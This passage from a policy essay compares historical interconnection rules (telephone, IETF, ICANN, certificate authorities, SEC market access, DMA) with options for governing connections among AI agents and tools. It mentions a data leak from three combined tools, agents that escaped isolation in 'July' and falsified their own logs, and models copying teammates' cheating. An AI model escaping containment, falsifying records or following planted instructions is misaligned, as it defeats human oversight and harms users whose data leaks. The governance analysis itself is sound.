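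The FCC replaced AT&T's interface with a registration programme in the mid-1970s. Anyone could plug in a device directly if its model was registered as meeting technical criteria against four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing machines, and worse service for other people. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) explains that the main duty fell on telephone companies, which had to accept any device that passed. Manufacturers could ignore the criteria, but then few people could use their products. The rules did not generally cover how well a device worked. The FCC credits them with lower prices and a wide range of new equipment, including computer modems.

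Detailed rules also became outdated. The FCC could change them only through a slow formal procedure, so some new equipment, such as DSL modems, needed special waivers. In 2001 it made industry bodies responsible for the technical criteria. Manufacturers must still test their devices, but they can then either get a certificate from a private body or declare compliance themselves, according to *Part 68 Frequently Asked Questions*. They also list the device in a public database, and the FCC hears appeals about the standards. A telephone company can disconnect a harmful device immediately if that is reasonable, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incidence of harm* it must promptly tell the customer, allow a repair and explain the right to complain.

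Much of this would suit AI tools. If the maker of a popular AI application refused a rival's tool on safety grounds, a regulator could ask it to name the harm and apply the same standard to its own tools. But engineers can test for the four telephone harms one device at a time, and each tool in the three-tool leak would pass if tested alone. The telephone company also owned the line and could disconnect a customer, but nobody owns the connection between an MCP host and a server.

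The telephone rules also raised the question of whether the states or the federal government should regulate equipment. In the early 1970s, several states planned to ban customer-owned equipment unless people used it only for calls between states. Hardly any telephones met that condition, because people used them for local calls over 97% of the time. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit upheld federal authority because conflicting state rules would have made the federal ones useless. An MCP server that answers requests from all fifty states would face a similar problem if each state wrote its own rules for connections.

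### Voluntary standards and the address book

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, publishes most of the internet's technical standards, which are voluntary. Voluntary standards work well when following them benefits the person who does it. For example, the maker of a mail program has a reason to follow the email standard because a program that ignores it can't exchange mail.

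Voluntary standards work less well when they mainly benefit strangers. Since 2000 the IETF has recommended that networks discard outgoing packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood their victims with traffic. Many networks still let such packets through, because filtering costs them money and mostly protects other networks. Truthful safety labels on MCP tools have the same weakness, because the toolmaker does the work of labeling but the benefit goes mainly to people who combine the tool with somebody else's.

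Internet names and numbers need more central management than protocols do, because two organisations can't both own the same address. ICANN, a non-profit, coordinates the top of this system. It has more power than the IETF, since a website without a domain name is hard to reach, but it is reluctant to use that power as a punishment. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and it refused, saying its role was to keep the internet working.

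A directory of AI agents could similarly delist a fraudulent tool. Its operators would have trouble judging combinations of tools, because the directory records who published each tool but not which tools a particular person connects. If the operators also judged how people used the tools, users might stop trusting the directory as a neutral record.

### The browser's list of trusted issuers

When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate issued by a certificate authority, a company that vouches that the site controls its address. Browser and operating system makers decide which authorities to trust. For most of the web's history, almost any trusted authority could vouch for almost any site, so one careless authority endangered everyone.

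In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one to impersonate Google and spy on people in Iran. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of this becoming public, and it was bankrupt within a month. In 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, a much larger authority, after repeated failures. They phased this in over more than a year because an immediate ban would have broken many legitimate sites. Chrome has also required new certificates to appear in public logs since 2018, so a bank can discover a certificate that it never requested.

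Browser makers have this power because people reach websites through their software, not because any law gave it to them. Since most people use Chrome, a decision by Google alone can end a certificate authority's business, and unlike a telephone manufacturer, the authority has no regulator to appeal to. The makers of popular AI applications are in much the same position as browser makers. They could refuse to connect to a server whose owner had broken the rules, and the owner would lose most of its users almost immediately.

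A certificate verifies who runs a site but doesn't guarantee how the site behaves, so all three tools in the leak could have valid certificates.

### The broker between the customer and the exchange

Stock exchanges accept orders only from member brokers. By 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, without checking them first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. When the SEC (2010) announced its solution, its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared unchecked access to lending a car to a friend who has no licence.

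The market access rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed the customer's credit limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, except for some tasks that it can assign to another broker, and cannot accept a customer's assurance that its own software is safe in place of them. The broker's chief executive must certify the checks every year.

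Some firms argued that exchanges should check orders, since an exchange could treat them all alike. The SEC left the main duty with brokers but allowed exchanges to add their own checks. Brokers are well placed to check orders because they must study a customer's finances and trading habits to set a sensible limit.

A customer may also trade on several exchanges at once. If it uses five and its total limit is $1 million, the SEC allows the broker to set a separate limit of $200,000 at each, but the customer can't then shift $100,000 of unused limit from one exchange to another. Unless the broker can add up the orders across all five, it has to assume, for each order, that the customer has reached its limits on the other four exchanges.

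The rule has not prevented every accident. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule, finding that the firm had lacked adequate checks at the last point before orders left its systems. The rule had at least made one firm clearly responsible for those checks.

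The SEC's rule would probably not have stopped the Flash Crash either. It covers securities, and the crash began in futures, which another agency regulates. More importantly, stopping the crash required a pause for the whole market. A limit on each customer might never have blocked anyone, because the fund could afford its trades and the high-frequency traders held few contracts at a time.

For AI, the host application is the closest equivalent to the broker. It passes on every tool call the model makes, so it can check each call before sending it. A similar rule would make the host's owner responsible for that check and bar the owner from relying on a toolmaker's claims about a tool.

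### Openness by order

The EU's Digital Markets Act addresses the opposite problem, large companies that refuse to connect. It requires the biggest platforms to open certain services to rivals, and the European Commission can fine platforms that don't comply up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Meta, for example, must let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp if they ask.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The law requires the same level of security for messages to and from other services, and lets Meta take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its users. But Meta cannot control what another company's app does with a message after decrypting it. The first outside services to connect, in late 2025, were two small newcomers, so the duty to connect has done little so far to weaken WhatsApp's position.

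Apple has a similar dispute with the Commission, which told it in 2025 to let other companies' smartwatches show iPhone notifications as fully as its own watch does. Apple objected that notifications contain private messages, which other companies could then read. The risk is real, but Apple sells a competing watch, so it isn't a neutral judge of how serious the risk is.

If a regulator ordered the maker of a dominant AI assistant to accept every outside tool, the maker would find it harder to refuse a dangerous combination of tools. It could accept outside tools and still block dangerous combinations if the same limits applied to every company's tools, including its own. For example, the assistant could accept any company's file tool but forbid all file tools in a session that also reads web pages and sends messages.

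### Who can stop a combination

The precedents differ most in what is visible to whoever can refuse. The last two columns show how each model applies to the three-tool leak, first when the leak occurs within one application and then when it is split between two companies' agents.

| Model | Who can refuse | What they see | One application | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone rules | Network owner | One device at a time | No | No |
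| Voluntary standards | Anyone who adopts the rule | Their own part | If the host adopts it | If both adopt it |
| Names and numbers | Directory | Who owns each name | No | No |
| Browser trust lists | Application maker | Each site's identity and record | Only with an added check on combinations | No |
| Market access rule | Gateway's operator | Everything one customer sends | Yes | Only by assuming the worst |
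| DMA | European Commission | How large platforms treat rivals | No | No |

A host can stop the leak within one application because all three tools' results pass through it. Stopping it between two companies is harder, because the host may have no record of which tools the other agent has. The SEC expects a broker that cannot add up a customer's orders to assume the worst about what it can't see. The host can do the same by treating any outside agent as able to read hostile web pages and send messages to anyone. A session that had read private files could then not contact an outside agent at all.

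This would be safe but very restrictive. The restaurant manager's agent could no longer read the inventory and then ask suppliers for tomatoes. A more practical host would let the agent send only an approved form with the ingredient, the quantity and the delivery date. The restaurant would still reveal that it had run out of tomatoes, but a stranger could not use the form to extract its payroll data.

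Assuming the worst protects a company's own data but does little about harms that no company could recognise on its own. Two agents can each run a harmless-looking half of a dangerous program, and thousands of agents can cause a crash by each making a reasonable sale. Checks on outgoing requests also miss harmful inaction. In the pharmacy case, the application ordered nothing, so a gateway would have had no order to examine.

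### An insulated economy with four layers

Tomašev and colleagues would give somebody that wider view by moving agents into a controlled market, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They propose four layers of protection:

- **market design**, which sets the rules, prices and permissions for agents' dealings with each other;
- **safeguards on each agent**, such as resistance to planted instructions and a reliable way to shut it down;
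- **monitoring**, by people and software that look for dangerous patterns across the market;
- **regulation**, including liability, insurance and international agreements.

To join the market, the restaurant's agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. Its registered role, such as buyer, would determine which data and tools it could use. Before a high-stakes job, it might have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The market would record its decisions in a log that nobody could alter without being detected, and a person would approve any payment to the outside world. If transactions suddenly multiplied, automatic circuit breakers could raise fees, slow the busiest agents or pause the whole market.

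The market could also have separate compartments. An agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to call one that reads data. This comes close to a rule against dangerous combinations, and it could work across companies because the market's operator would see both agents.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging agents for the harm they cause to others. For example, if one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, other agents' searches get slower and less accurate. Under the proposal, an agent would pay a high fee to add an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are sometimes useful, so the fee would have to depend on the task. Careful agents could also lose customers to careless ones, because running more checks makes them more expensive. To address this,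 the researchers suggest a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more, but this works only if buyers value the certificate and its issuer can measure the risk.

The design's central difficulty is the "leakage problem". An agent economy is worth having only if it can affect the real world, but any channel that allows this could also let harm out. Human approval may fail if requests arrive faster than people can read them, or if a capable system learns to manipulate the reviewers. The July break-in, by agents that were supposed to be working alone, suggests that even strict isolation is hard to achieve.

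Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because the agents' interactions are visible while a model's internal reasoning is not. This depends on the agents using monitored channels and recording the truth there. A tamper-proof log prevents later changes to an entry but doesn't ensure that the entry was accurate to begin with. Some of the July agents falsified entries in their own records.

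The layers also need to fail independently. If each of four layers missed 10% of dangerous events and the misses were unrelated, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. If all four relied on the same AI model and shared its blind spots, as many as one in ten could get through. Tomašev and colleagues make independence a condition of their framework, but several of their safeguards use AI as a judge or monitor, so keeping the failures independent would take deliberate effort.

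The operator of such a market would hold the registry, the logs and the power to pause everyone's business. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take control of this system and use it against its purpose. They also want some of the thresholds that trigger a pause kept secret, since agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy makes sense for security, but an honest company whose agent is suspended might never learn which rule it broke. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* that intervening too early might suppress useful cooperation between agents, while waiting might let a network become dangerous before anyone notices.

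Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures do not yet exist in working form. But companies could adopt some of them separately. For example, they could use roles to limit agents' permissions without building a whole new economy.

### Identifiers and shared infrastructure

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to aviation, where an investigator can look up the record of one particular Boeing 747 or of all 747s. Someone who encounters an unfamiliar agent could use its identifier to find its safety certificates, any past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

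*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, extends the idea to shared systems outside the agents, much as secure web connections support online shopping without being part of any shop. These systems would link actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents deal with each other, and help people detect and undo harm. For example, a separate channel for agents' traffic would let a company shut out agents in an emergency without shutting out its human customers. Another example is a way to reverse an agent's actions, such as a period in which a buyer can cancel a mistaken order.

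Identifiers would help most after something had gone wrong. If every A2A message carried one, two companies could match their records and work out which agent had sent a stolen file and where it went. Identifiers would not stop the leak, because an agent with a valid identifier can still follow a hostile instruction. A criminal could also run an agent with no identifier or rent someone else's, so the system would deter people only if most services turned unidentified agents away.

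Giving agents identifiers would reduce privacy and openness somewhat. If a person's agent used the same identifier everywhere, a clinic, a lender and a trade union could compare records and learn that the same person had contacted all three. A new identifier for every session would prevent this. A trusted body could keep the link to the person's name and reveal it only after an incident, much as a vehicle registry does for number plates, but that body would hold a very sensitive list. And if banks and shops accepted only certain issuers' identifiers, those issuers would decide whose agents could do business, and a hobbyist's agent might be shut out even though it had never harmed anyone.

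### The case for regulating models or uses

Opponents of rules for connections can point out that the same MCP message format carries both weather reports and stolen files, so a connection is neither dangerous nor safe in itself. A rule aimed at the protocol would also be easy to avoid, since most agents with a command line can reach the same services without MCP. The July agents did not need a standard protocol to organise. If compliance were expensive, companies might go back to improvised scripts that nobody monitors, and volunteers might stop publishing tools.

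Models are in some ways easier to regulate effectively than the connections between them. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a regulator can find those companies, and improving a model protects people in every connection that uses it. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied its teammates' cheating, and no change to the network between the agents would have guaranteed that result.

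Rules for particular uses have a different advantage in that they apply whatever caused the mistake. A pharmacy regulator could require a pharmacist to review the stock of essential heart drugs every day, which would catch the missing order whether the error came from a model, a script or an employee. Regulators of medicine, banking and aviation already know which mistakes are serious in their fields, while a general regulator of AI protocols would have to learn this from scratch.

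Rules for models and rules for uses both leave gaps. A regulator who tested each model separately could miss the kind of harm that Jones and colleagues produced by combining a strong model with a weak one. Developers also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Rules for uses apply only to regulated activities, and someone who connects her own files, browser and email at home may not be doing anything a sector regulator oversees.

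The objections are strongest against a licensing system for protocols or toolmakers, and much weaker against a duty on large host applications to check what leaves a session, like the market access rule. Such a duty would not apply to the volunteer, and switching from MCP to a command line would not avoid it, because the host runs the commands too. The host would have to inspect a lot of private material, though it could do so on the user's own machine. The duty would also do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, since anyone with some programming skill can write a host without the check.
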